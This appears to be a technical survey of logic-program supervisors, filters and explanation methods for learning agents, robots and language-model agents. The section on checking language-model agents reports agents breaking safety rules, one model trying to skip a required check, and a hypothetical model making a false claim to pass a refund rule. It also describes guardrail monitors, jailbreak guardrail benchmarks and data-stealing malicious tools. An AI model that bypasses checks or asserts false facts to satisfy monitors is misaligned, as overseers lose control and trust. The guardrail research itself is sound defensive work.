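*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes a filter for controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. The filter is the earlier Pac-Man supervisor that Hatschka and colleagues compared with their own. Its rules are in defeasible deontic logic, and the theorem prover SPINdle applies them, so it uses neither Prolog nor ASP.

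The player can move in four directions or stop, and the only norm is that it must not eat ghosts. Eating a ghost isn't one of these five actions, so further rules define which actions count as eating one. For example, moving north counts if the ghost is edible and within one cell of where the player would land. The definition is cautious because the ghost also moves, unpredictably.

Without the filter, a player that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game over 100 games. With the filter it ate none, and it won 92% of its games instead of 87%. Its average score fell by 292 points, less than the 340 points that 1.7 ghosts are worth, so the filter doesn't seem to have harmed its play otherwise. That it ate none was partly due to luck or to the particular player, since a few ghosts were still eaten under the same supervisor in the longer test by Hatschka and colleagues.

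In a version that banned eating only blue ghosts, violations occurred when the player swallowed a power pellet, which makes ghosts edible, and reached a ghost in the same move. The ghost wasn't edible before the move, so no rule applied. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts wrongly because it can't recognise that the act is wrong. The game tracked where the pellets were, but the facts passed to the prover covered only the player and the ghosts. A wider choice of facts would have exposed the danger. They instead added a rule that keeps the player away from four risky spots when a ghost is near. In the next 100 games, the player ate no blue ghosts, but its win rate fell from 94% to 87%.

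If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. This can favour the wrong action. An action that complies with three norms and violates two scores 1, while an action that complies with one norm and violates one scores 0.

Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, rebuilt the supervisor in ASP with the deolingo tool, and their version counts only violations. If several actions tie, it can compare the values behind the norms they violate, such as safety and doing one's job. They tested it on a simulated taxi that has to deliver a passenger but must go to a safe place if a hurricane develops. These are the average violations per episode, over 100 episodes:

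| Duty | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| be at a safe place in an emergency | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| if not there yet, head towards one | 6.97 | 0 |
| be at the destination if a passenger is aboard | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| if not there yet, head towards it | 0.39 | 0 |

The filter eliminated violations of the two duties that the taxi can fulfil with a single move. The taxi can't reach a shelter instantly, so at every step on the way it violates the duty to be in one, and the number of these violations partly reflects travel time. The share of passengers delivered fell from 98% to 55%. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place until the episode ran out of time. A real taxi could finish the trip after the storm, so the drop probably overstates how much obeying the norms reduces deliveries, but it does show how much performance can fall when norms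 are imposed on a controller after training.

The rules can also be used during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) let the learner choose any action and used the supervisor to penalize each violation. At each step, the prover then only has to check whether the chosen action is forbidden. In a Pac-Man test, the size of the penalty did not affect whether the method worked. Penalties alone don't guarantee that the player will follow the rules later, so it makes sense to train with the rules and keep the filter as well.

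### Advisers

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) keeps the rules in a separate Prolog program called RoTRA, because a regulator may not want to trust a car maker's code, which the maker may not want to reveal. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs, its intentions and a context, either "standard" or "emergency". RoTRA returns a list of actions, each marked "must" if it is a legal requirement in the UK Highway Code or "should" if it is only advice. The car then decides what to do.

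Collenette and colleagues went through all 307 rules of the Code by hand. They left out some, such as the rule against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others, and ended up with 313 Prolog facts. Rule 226, on lights in fog, became two, shown here with shorter names for the beliefs:

```
rule(r226a, standard, [poor_visibility], [],
    [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).
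rule(r226b, standard, [good_visibility], [], [must-fog_lights_off]).
```

The first list in each fact holds beliefs and the second holds intentions. A fact applies if the car has sent everything in both lists. If the car reports neither reduced nor clear visibility, neither fact applies, and the car gets no advice about its fog lights from this rule.

Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA with simulated cars in three situations: a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake, and a right turn across oncoming traffic. A car that followed all the advice handled all three well. A "morally bankrupt" car, which obeyed only the "must" items, stopped at red lights but stayed in the overtaking lane and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They describe this car as driving legally, strictly speaking. But the Code legally requires consideration for other road users, and RoTRA's sample reply to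 a car that has left its fog lights on includes this requirement as `must-consideration_others`. The "morally bankrupt" car broke the requirement because nobody had defined it in terms that a car can act on.

RoTRA only advises the car and can't stop it from doing anything. As one remedy, Collenette and colleagues suggest putting RoTRA in a monitor that records or reports each time the car departs from the advice. RoTRA also doesn't check whether its recommendations conflict, and it doesn't represent the Code's implicit ranking, in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, and temporary signs override permanent ones. A car that receives "stop" and "go" together therefore has to work out which came from the officer.

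Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, write the Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into Prolog. This makes the rules easier for lawyers to check. They then link the Prolog program to a traffic simulation.

### Planners

A logic program can also choose the action itself. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, wrote 35 driving rules for s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a query as Prolog does. Each action has conditions that recommend it and exceptions that rule it out:

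```
select_action(accelerate, T) :- acc_conditions(T),
    not neg_select_action(accelerate, T).
neg_select_action(accelerate, T) :- traffic_light(red, T).
```

Two further exceptions apply, one when the car is above the speed limit and the other when its lane isn't clear. Kothawade and colleagues ran the program on street scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made from a car. They report that the program decided correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed.

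Collenette and colleagues distinguish ethical reasoning that helps to generate a robot's actions from a separate "governor" that can veto them. They cite the Andersons' eldercare robot as an example of the first approach. The robot ranks its available actions using a duty principle, expressed as clauses learned from cases.

Looking several moves ahead solves a problem that filters have. A filter may approve a step because it breaks no rule, even though every step after it will. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, use clingo to repair the choices of a learned controller over the next few moves. In their example game, a player crosses a garden to reach a target and kills any plant or frog it steps on. After it has learned the fastest route, somebody adds the norm that it must not kill. The part of the program that deals with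 plants looks like this, with one variable renamed:

```
plant(4,4).
player(0,2,6).
p_n(T) | p_s(T) | p_w(T) | p_e(T) :- T = 1..k.
player(T,C2,R) :- player(T-1,C,R), p_w(T), C2 = C-1.
:~ player(T,C,R), plant(C,R). [1@2]
#maximize { R@1,T : reward(R,A,T) }.
```

The third line makes the solver choose a direction for each of the next `k` moves, and the fourth determines where a move west leads. The weak constraint penalizes stepping on a plant. The last line makes the solver prefer moves that the learned controller rates highly, but at a lower priority level than the norm. As printed, the weak constraint has the problem with identical brackets described earlier, so clingo gives a plan that crushes three plants the same penalty as a plan that crushes one. Writing `[1@2, T]` would add a penalty for each.

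Frogs are harder to handle because they move. If the solver chose the frog's moves under an ordinary constraint, it could find a plan in which the frog hops out of the way, just as the serving robot's solver could assume that the tea was cold. Adam and Eiter use an encoding called saturation, which accepts a plan only if it is safe whatever the frog does. Finding such a plan is harder than the usual NP-complete problems, even when the plan has to be reasonably short, so their method plans only a few moves ahead and then replans. When the player plans two moves ahead, it spares the frog but may never reach the target. Adam and Eiter report that the method works well even in tests that demand fast responses.

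To plan, the solver needs a model of how the world changes, while a filter for single actions can largely do without one. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point this out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* and add that the method handles only duties that apply at every moment, not duties with a deadline. For a home robot, it is probably best to start with a filter. Planning is worth the effort once the log shows the robot getting into situations where every option is forbidden.

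### What limits speed

An ASP solver copies each clause once for every combination of names. In planning, every time step is another name, so the number of copies grows quickly. If the garden has 20 columns and 20 rows and the plan has ten moves, the clause for moving west has up to 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 copies. A clause that compares the player's position with the frog's has five variables and up to 10 × 20⁴ = 1.6 million copies. Solvers leave out copies that can never apply, but a robot in a cluttered room can still spend most of its time making copies.

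Prolog skips the step, but its search may never end, as with the reordered list program in the first section. A robot therefore needs a time limit on every query and a rule for what to do when the limit passes. If it treated an unfinished query as showing that an action is not forbidden, it would be most likely to act without a completed check in the most complicated situations.

RoTRA avoids both problems because its rules contain no variables and Prolog only has to run through a list of 313 facts. In 2022, a query from a car approaching a red light took 2,453 inference steps and about a millisecond on a desktop computer.

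The s(CASP) system keeps the variables and examines only the clauses relevant to the query. In 2021, on a laptop, the driving program took an average of 106 milliseconds per scene on a campus and 413 in a city. The slowest scene took 873 milliseconds. Kothawade and colleagues planned on one decision per second, with half of the second for vision, so the slowest scene took well over the remaining 500 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 14 metres between decisions. Household tasks allow more time. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) cites VECSR, a system that uses s(CASP) to plan and carry out tasks in a simulated home.

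Designers can also give the reasoner less to do. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to write new rules about which ghosts are in range whenever the positions change than to give SPINdle the rules for every possible position at once. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes that an agent monitor only the conditions its designer considers relevant, each at its own frequency and with a repair to apply if it fails. A robot might check for people nearby ten times a second but check only once a minute whether it still has consent to record.

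### Errors in perception

None of the results so far include mistakes in perception. The games supply their facts directly, Kothawade and colleagues used scenes labelled by hand, and Collenette and colleagues assume that the car's beliefs are true. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that correct labels for every situation are a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that software for detecting objects in images could supply the labels. Such software is usually a neural network and makes mistakes.

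In the driving clauses above, a red light is an exception to accelerating, so if the camera misses the light, the program may accelerate even though its derivation contains no errors. Kothawade and colleagues claim that their system's decisions will always be correct if the rules and the input are correct, but correct input is harder to ensure than correct rules.

Rules can catch some errors. A small piece of tape can make a network read a speed limit of 35 as 85. Kothawade and colleagues add a clause that takes the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable speed for the surroundings, shown here with other variable names:

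```
max_speed(Place, Max) :- reasonable_speed(Place, Usual),
    posted_speed_limit(Place, Sign),
    minimum(Usual, Sign, Max), not abnormal(Place, Max).
```

If 40 is reasonable for a city street, the car now drives at 40 instead of 85, but that is still 5 over the limit of 35. The clause doesn't help when the network reads a limit as too low. If it reads 85 as 35 on a motorway, the car slows to 35 among much faster traffic.

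No such check is available for a word like "distressed", and a robot with a good rule and a good detector can still often act wrongly. Suppose that undressed users ask the curtain robot to open the curtains 1,000 times, and that they are highly distressed on 20 of those occasions. The detector recognises 90% of cases of high distress and raises a false alarm for 5% of calm users. It detects 18 of the 20 distressed users, but also reports 49 of the 980 calm ones as distressed. The robot therefore opens the curtains 67 times, and 49 of those times (73%) it exposes an undressed user who is calm. The rule and the clauses are as the carers intended, but the errors outnumber the correct openings because high distress is rare.

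Asking for two alarms in a row helps less than it might seem to, since whatever fooled the detector once, such as a grimace or a shadow, will often fool it again. A better remedy is to stop forcing the detector's score into yes or no. Suppose that a stricter threshold picks out 60% of distressed users and only 0.5% of calm ones. The perception software can report `certain` above the strict threshold and `possible` between the two, and the program can treat them differently:

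```
obligatory(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)), distress(U, certain).
obligatory(ask_if_upset(U)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    -dressed(U), distress(U, possible).
```

With rounded numbers, the 1,000 requests then divide up like this:

| Detector's report | Distressed users | Calm users | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 12 | 5 | opens the curtains |
| possible | 6 | 44 | asks first |
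| neither | 2 | 931 | leaves them closed and explains |

The robot now exposes 5 calm users instead of 49, but it asks 50 questions and still fails two distressed users. The people who wrote the rule must decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, and they can't do so unless somebody has measured the detector's error rates in the kind of home where the robot will work.

Errors also add up across a rule's conditions. If a rule has four conditions and the robot reads each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it reads all four correctly only about 81% of the time. A long list of exceptions may therefore make a rule more humane as written, but it also gives the robot more conditions to read correctly from its sensors.

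### Checking language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to cancel a booking, or by calling a robot's skills. Without checks, the model can generate almost any call and often generates bad ones. In tests for *ProbGuard* (2025), a household agent based on the small model GPT-4o-mini broke safety rules in 41% of cases without monitoring. Developers have therefore begun to filter these calls with rule programs before they reach the tools. Many of these programs use Python checks or temporal logic, not Prolog or ASP.

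Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, do use ASP. Their program, which runs in clingo, first decides whether an agent may have a tool at all, and later whether it may make a particular call. One of their sample rules denies any tool that can both run system commands and reach the network:

```
deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).
```

The test used eight harmless tools and eight altered copies that secretly did things like stealing data. Given the tools' descriptions, traces of their system calls and the results of trial runs, the program rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. When it was also given facts from the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones, including an administrative tool that can run other programs and capture the screen. It placed restrictions on every harmless tool it accepted.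 More evidence made the program stricter about powerful tools, because its rules couldn't distinguish having a dangerous ability from misusing it.

For individual calls, the program gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios. So did ordinary Python code and a language model that received the same facts and a full statement of the policy. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that all three methods implement the policy as intended. ASP's contribution here is that the same facts always produce the same verdict, and anyone can trace it. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of calls and about effects that a tool hadn't declared. Reading a private file and sending a message may each be fine, but sending a message just after reading the file may not be. A filter needs a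 record of earlier calls to detect such combinations.

Checking rules is also much faster than running models. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time safeguards add to a simulated household task. AgentSpec, which only matches text and states against written rules, added almost no time. Small models trained as safety classifiers added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. RoboGuard and RoboSafe, which combine rules with calls to a general language model, added 7.59 and 22.81 seconds.

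RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a language model to turn general rules such as "do not harm others" into temporal-logic constraints for the robot's current map, so developers do not have to list every hazardous area. Temporal logic is less suited to exceptions and permissions, though. Neufeld argues that it is ideal for straightforward safety constraints but not for legal or ethical norms.

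The model can also do its work in advance. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy once into checks that run in microseconds. An alternative method, in which a language model verifies each call that changes something, made airline-booking simulations take 74% longer. *NOMOS* also describes FORGE, in which a language model translates a policy into Datalog, a restricted form of logic programming, and people review the result before a monitor enforces it. *LabGuard* (2026) compiles written laboratory rules for robots in a similar way. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses inductive logic programming to refine safety rules from records of safe and unsafe behaviour.

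The checks in *NOMOS* accept facts only from the results of real tool calls and from what the user wrote, never from the model's own claims. Any such filter should do the same. Otherwise, the model could satisfy a rule about refunds by claiming that a customer is entitled to one, even if the claim were false.

Blocking forbidden actions can make an agent more or less successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks on an agent's actions raised the share of tasks it completed, because they stopped it from making forbidden database changes that it couldn't repair afterwards. The simulated taxi, by contrast, made fewer deliveries because its forbidden moves were the ones that got the passenger to the destination. Success also depends on what happens after an action is refused. In *Soteria* (2026), the guard returns an error with a list of the actions available at that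 point. In one example, the model tried to skip a required check, received the error, and corrected itself in the next two steps.

*SafeMind* (2025), a set of safety tests for robots controlled by language models, uses a language model rather than fixed rules to judge the results. It argues that everyday instructions vary too much to map reliably onto logical forms. This is a strong objection to a program that has to interpret instructions. A filter has an easier task because it only has to interpret actions, and a robot has a limited list of those. SafeMind itself first checks automatically that every proposed action is on the robot's list. The difficulty returns when a rule depends on the conditions around an action. "Pour the water" is one skill with a fixed name, but whether it is harmful depends on what is under the jug, and a detector or model has to recognise that before a rule can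 apply.

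## Turning a derivation into a plain-language justification

When the robot refuses to open the curtains, the curtain rule also obliges it to explain why. Suppose that Ada asks, and that no fact shows her to be dressed or highly distressed. The refusal then follows from one clause, written here for Prolog with `\+` in place of `not`:

```
forbidden(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    \+ dressed(U), \+ highly_distressed(U).
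```

The robot has to turn this into something it can say to Ada.

### Messages written in advance

The simplest method is to attach a prewritten sentence to each clause. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, the robot tells the user that "the curtains cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed". Whoever writes the rule can word the explanation tactfully, and the robot only has to identify which clause applied.

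A fixed message is right only if the clause applied for the reason its author had in mind. "I can't open the curtains because you aren't dressed" gives the wrong reason when a towel covers the camera. A fixed message also can't include details that vary, such as which garment the camera failed to find. Fixed messages may still be enough for a robot with a few dozen simple clauses, provided that somebody checks each message against its clause's conditions. Here the check would change the message to "I can't open the curtains because I can't tell that you're dressed."

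### A meta-interpreter

Prolog normally answers yes and discards the steps that led there. A meta-interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs written in its own language, can repeat the search and keep the steps:

```
prove(true, []) :- !.
prove((A, B), Steps) :- !, prove(A, S1), prove(B, S2),
    append(S1, S2, Steps).
prove(\+ A, [no_proof(A)]) :- !, \+ prove(A, _).
prove(A, [because(A, Steps)]) :- clause(A, Body), prove(Body, Steps).
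```

Facts have the body `true`, which needs no steps. If two conditions are joined by "and", the interpreter proves both and joins their records. For a negated condition, it tries to prove the condition and notes `no_proof` if it fails. For anything else, the built-in `clause` finds a clause with a matching head, and the interpreter proves its body. (The `!` stops Prolog from trying the later lines as well.) The query `?- prove(forbidden(open(curtains)), Proof).` gives:

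```
[because(forbidden(open(curtains)),
    [because(asks(ada, open(curtains)), []),
     no_proof(dressed(ada)),
     no_proof(highly_distressed(ada))])]
```

A few more clauses can print this record with indentation and the word "because". *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* (2026) calls such a record a proof tree and notes that two Datalog systems, Soufflé and Nemo, can already produce one for any fact they derive.

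The interpreter needs a separate line for comparisons such as `R >= 3`, because `clause` can't look inside built-in operations. If the clothing detector has never reported anything about anyone, Prolog would normally stop with an error, but `clause` just fails, so the robot refuses Ada's request and gives a reason that sounds normal. The interpreter also searches for the proof again after the decision. If Ada has put on a jumper in the meantime, that proof no longer exists, so the robot should save the facts it used and explain from those.

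The main weakness is that `no_proof(dressed(ada))` is a dead end. The record doesn't show how the attempt to prove that Ada is dressed failed.

### Justification trees and sentence templates

s(CASP) can explain the failure too. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe how its compiler adds "dual" clauses, which state when each statement fails. Suppose that the robot counts Ada as dressed if she is wearing a top and a skirt:

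```
dressed(U) :- wears(U, top), wears(U, skirt).
```

In simplified form, the compiler adds:

```
not dressed(U) :- not wears(U, top).
not dressed(U) :- wears(U, top), not wears(U, skirt).
```

s(CASP) can now prove `not dressed(ada)` as it proves anything else, and the proof becomes part of the justification tree. To put the tree into English, the programmer writes a template for each predicate:

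```
#pred forbidden(open(curtains)) :: 'the robot must not open the curtains'.
#pred asks(U, open(curtains)) :: '@(U) asked the robot to open the curtains'.
#pred dressed(U) :: '@(U) is dressed'.
#pred wears(U, G) :: '@(U) is wearing a @(G)'.
#pred highly_distressed(U) :: '@(U) is highly distressed'.
```

The system replaces `@(U)` with a name and supplies the connecting words. If the camera detects a skirt but no top, the output is roughly:

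```
the robot must not open the curtains, because
    ada asked the robot to open the curtains, and
    there is no evidence that ada is dressed, because
        there is no evidence that ada is wearing a top.
    there is no evidence that ada is highly distressed.
```

The robot can use this to tell Ada, "I'm leaving the curtains closed because I have no evidence that you're dressed. I can't see a top." If she is wearing one, she now knows that the robot failed to see it.

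The words "there is no evidence that" are what s(CASP) prints for `not`. For strong negation it prints "it is not the case that", and for a statement that it assumed without proof, "it is assumed that". These phrases keep apart the cases that the fixed message ran together:

| Condition in the clause | What the robot may say |
|---|---|
| `not dressed(ada)` | there is no evidence that Ada is dressed |
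| `-dressed(ada)` | Ada is not dressed |
| `not dressed(ada), not -dressed(ada)` | I can't tell whether Ada is dressed |

A programmer can undo this by writing a template for the negated condition. In an example from Arias and colleagues, Bob either goes to the opera or stays at home, and their template turns `not home(D)` into "Bob does not stay at home". This is harmless because Bob has only those two options, but a similar template for `not dressed(U)` would again make the robot tell a dressed woman that she is undressed.

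In 2020, Arias and colleagues timed the system on a medical advice program that encodes about 80 pages of rules for treating heart failure. A query about one drug took 0.34 seconds without a justification, and producing one added at most 15%. A 2026 survey by Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, still lists speed as a problem for explanation tools, because most must reconstruct the reasoning after the solver has finished.

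### Explaining a solver's answer set

A solver such as clingo returns a set of statements without showing how they depend on one another. The tool xclingo then links each true statement to a rule that supports it and to the other true statements that the rule needed. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) shows that a second ASP program can do this linking, with exactly one answer set for each possible explanation. If two separate rules forbid an action, the designer gets an explanation for each.

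For the curtains, xclingo's tree would be:

```
forbidden(open(curtains))
  |__asks(ada, open(curtains))
```

In words, the robot must not open the curtains, because Ada asked it to open them. The negative conditions are missing because xclingo explains only statements that are in the answer set. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (2020) defends this with the example of a light that has stayed off, where the reasons nobody turned it on are irrelevant to explaining why it remained off. But exceptions to rules of conduct are mostly negative conditions, and in this case those conditions are the entire reason for the refusal.

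One remedy is xclingo's `trace_rule` annotation, which attaches a sentence to a rule and so allows the programmer to mention the negative conditions by hand. Another is to turn the lack of evidence into a statement of its own:

```
unconfirmed(dressed(U)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)), not dressed(U).
```

If the prohibition has `unconfirmed(dressed(U))` as a condition, it will appear in the tree. A designer can also choose a different tool. The survey by Eiter and colleagues compares what the tools support:

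| Tool | Explains absent statements | Choice rules | Weak constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | yes | no | no |
| xclingo | no | yes | no |
| xASP2 | yes | yes | no |
| UCOREXPLAIN | yes | yes | no |
| DWASP | only why there is no answer set | yes | yes |

The last column matters for Omar, who asked for water while fasting. The robot withheld it because, under the weak constraints, breaking the request rule carried a lower penalty than breaking the fasting rule. No tool in the survey directly explains why one answer set is better than the rest. The survey suggests adding a constraint that demands a lower penalty and then asking why the program has no answer set. This is unnecessary for Omar, because his program records the broken request rule and the level of each rule. The robot can say, "I know you asked for water, but you're fasting before an operation, and that rule is more important."

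### Prohibitions that leave no trace

Suppose that the programmer has written the curtain rule as a constraint:

```
{ do(open(curtains)) }.
:- do(open(curtains)), asks(U, open(curtains)),
    not dressed(U), not highly_distressed(U).
```

The only answer set lacks `do(open(curtains))` but doesn't show why. s(CASP) checks constraints as part of every query and can print the result, but by default Ada would hear that "the global constraint number 1 holds".

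To make a prohibition explainable, the program can derive `forbidden(open(curtains))` and enforce it with one general constraint, as in the first section. The prohibition then stays in the surviving answer set, where any of the tools can explain it. Naming a constraint by deriving `broken(privacy)` from its conditions and then ruling out `broken(privacy)` doesn't help, because the name appears only in the answer sets that the solver throws away.

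If the constraints come from somebody else and can't be rewritten, the designer can force the action and find which constraints conflict with it. Adding `:- not do(open(curtains)).` leaves the program with no answer set, and the designer then looks for a smallest set of constraints that is enough to cause this. *LLM-ARC* (2024) explains the conclusions of ASP programs in a similar way, by adding the negation of the conclusion and finding the minimal set of rules that leads to a contradiction.

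The search must drop only constraints, not facts. Suppose that Ada is dressed, and the robot refuses to open the curtains because a window cleaner is outside. If the search can also drop facts, it may drop `dressed(ada)`. The privacy constraint then rules out opening the curtains, and the robot wrongly tells Ada that it refused because of her clothes.

### Answering "why not?"

Ada may ask why the robot won't open the curtains when it opened them yesterday. To answer, the program has to go through every clause that could have led to opening them and find where each one failed:

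| Clause that requires opening | Conditions that held | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| the user asked and is dressed | Ada asked | no evidence that she is dressed |
| the user asked, is not dressed and is highly distressed | Ada asked; no evidence that she is dressed | no evidence that she is highly distressed |

A meta-interpreter can build this table by trying each clause and noting the first condition it can't prove. s(CASP) justifies a failed query with the trace of the negated query, according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications* (2021) draws graphs for absent statements as well as present ones. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) treats each derivation as an argument and explains an absent statement by the arguments that attack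 it.

When several conditions fail, s(CASP) prints only one of them, to reduce search and keep the justification tree short. Arias and colleagues illustrate this with a patient called Peter, for whom the program rejects laser surgery. Peter can't afford the surgery, and he is already getting corrective lenses. Either reason would be enough to reject it, but the tree mentions only the money.

An explanation like this can be true and still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too much in savings and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model mentions only the savings when it explains the refusal. If the family spends the savings and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

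The study defines a test for this. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites, without a change to the request itself, would reverse the decision. To apply the test, we list the reasons for the refusal, where a reason is a smallest set of facts that is enough for refusal on its own. The explanation passes exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason. Suppose that Ada is undressed and calm, and the window cleaner is outside. The reasons are:

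- there is no evidence that Ada is dressed and none that she is highly distressed
- the window cleaner is outside

If the robot mentions only her clothes, Ada will get dressed, ask again and still be refused, so it has to mention the cleaner as well. In six of the seven rule sets the study examined, citing only one correct reason almost never helped when there were two or more. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact removed them all.

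For a logic program, the remedy is to collect every derivation of `forbidden(open(curtains))` before writing the sentence. Prolog does this with a single built-in command.

### Choosing what to say

The full tree suits an investigator, but it contains things that Ada doesn't need. She knows that she asked. The survey by Eiter and colleagues describes a method for deciding what to drop, which compares the actual outcome with the one the user expected:

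1. Find a program as close as possible to the real one in which the expected outcome holds. The designer lists in advance which facts the method may add.
2. Derive the actual outcome in the real program and the expected outcome in the altered one.
3. Remove whatever the two derivations share, and report the rest along with the change.

For Ada, adding `dressed(ada)` is enough to make the robot open the curtains. Both derivations use her request, so the explanation omits it: "I've left the curtains closed because I have no evidence that you're dressed. If I had, I would open them."

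Adding `highly_distressed(ada)` would also work and is just as small a change, but a robot that offered this explanation would be telling Ada that she can get her way by panicking. That's a good reason to exclude distress from the facts the method may add, even though it belongs in the full record.

The right justification also depends on who is asking. If a visitor asks why the curtains are closed, an accurate answer reveals that Ada has no clothes on, which the rule was meant to keep private. With xclingo, a programmer can store the sentences separately from the program and write different versions for different users, languages and levels of detail. The robot could tell the visitor that it is protecting somebody's privacy, and show a carer the whole tree.

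Shortening explanations with a general setting is riskier. s(CASP) has three levels of detail and a separate option for showing negative conditions. If a designer hides the negative conditions to shorten the text, Ada may get the same explanation xclingo gives, that the robot refused because she asked. The survey also reports a 2026 experiment on simplified explanations, in which grouping details helped people understand and leaving details out reduced their effort.

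### A study of a shopping robot

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, tested whether generated answers to "why" questions help people. Their robot shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch, but it has enough money for only one. It has a rule to leave with both items and a stronger rule not to leave with anything it hasn't bought, so it buys the glasses. The rules are in temporal logic, but the method would also work with a logic program that can plan.

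To answer a "why" question, the system first checks whether the premise is true. If the premise is false, the robot corrects it. For example, it answers "Why didn't you buy anything?" by saying that it bought the glasses. If the premise is true, the system looks for a course of action that would have made it false. If it finds none, as with "Why didn't you buy everything?", the robot says that this was impossible. If there is an alternative, the system compares it with what the robot did. When asked why it didn't leave with both items, the robot says that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. On request, it describes the theft it would have committed and names the rule against it.

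The comparison can also end in a tie. The robot could have bought the watch instead of the glasses without breaking a more important rule, and it says so. When a program has several equally good answer sets, the explanation should also report the tie, because any reason for preferring one of them would be made up.

Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people online and had usable data from 89. Each person read five conversations with the robot, in one of three styles:

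- the system's own answers
- vague answers written by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible"
- answers with the same content as the system's, but with the logical formulas barely translated

After each conversation, people rated three statements on a five-point scale. The F values below compare the differences between the groups with the differences within them, and the p values compare the system's answers with each of the other styles:

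| Statement | F(2, 86) | Variation due to style | Against vague answers | Against raw formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 14.26 | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 16.82 | 28% | p = .001 | p < .001 |
| I trust the robot to obey norms in a principled way | 5.70 | 12% | p = .060 | p = .004 |

People felt they understood the system's answers better than either alternative. The paper also concludes that the study confirmed its hypothesis that people would trust these answers more than both alternatives, but the difference from the vague answers was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level. The ratings only measure whether people thought they understood the robot. Participants did not have to predict what it would do next, which would have shown whether they actually understood it.

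In a companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user can also change the rules. If the user says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", the robot works out that it would have left with nothing. The user can then say "Make it so" to remove the rule. In the curtains example, "suppose I were dressed" would mean adding `dressed(ada)` to a copy of the facts and running the program again. Real changes need more protection than hypothetical ones. In the shopping robot, a new rule outranks all the earlier ones, whoever adds it, and Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove rules.

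### Rewording by language models

Templates produce stiff sentences, and somebody has to write one for every predicate. A language model can produce fluent text from the clauses alone. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues, 2025) measured how correct such text is, using rules that a program had extracted from a large database of facts. Three people rated the English versions of 100 rules for correctness, from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.94 with a plain prompt, and 4.21 when the prompt included the type of thing each variable stood for. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 4.67 when the prompt included both these types and instructions to reason step by step.

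Some errors involved adding content that wasn't in the rule, which GPT-3.5 Turbo did for about one in five rules with the plain prompt. Gemini occasionally added that the rule was probably flawed, which could be useful to a programmer but would be odd for a robot to say while enforcing the rule.

Those models are now old. Arunkumar V's November 2026 study covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model had to explain a refusal, given the policy and the request. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of explanations cited a true reason. When a refusal had several reasons, 23% to 99% of explanations pointed to a change that would work, and the strongest commercial models scored 92% or more. But with four or more independent reasons, six of the nine models or settings that used extended reasoning fell below 80%.

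Checking whether the cited reason was true was no better than chance at finding the explanations that failed. Language model judges had the same problem when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge found the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking for every applicable rule in the prompt also helped. The study concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should be built from the decision procedure. For a robot with a logic program, this means giving the model the derivations as well as the policy.

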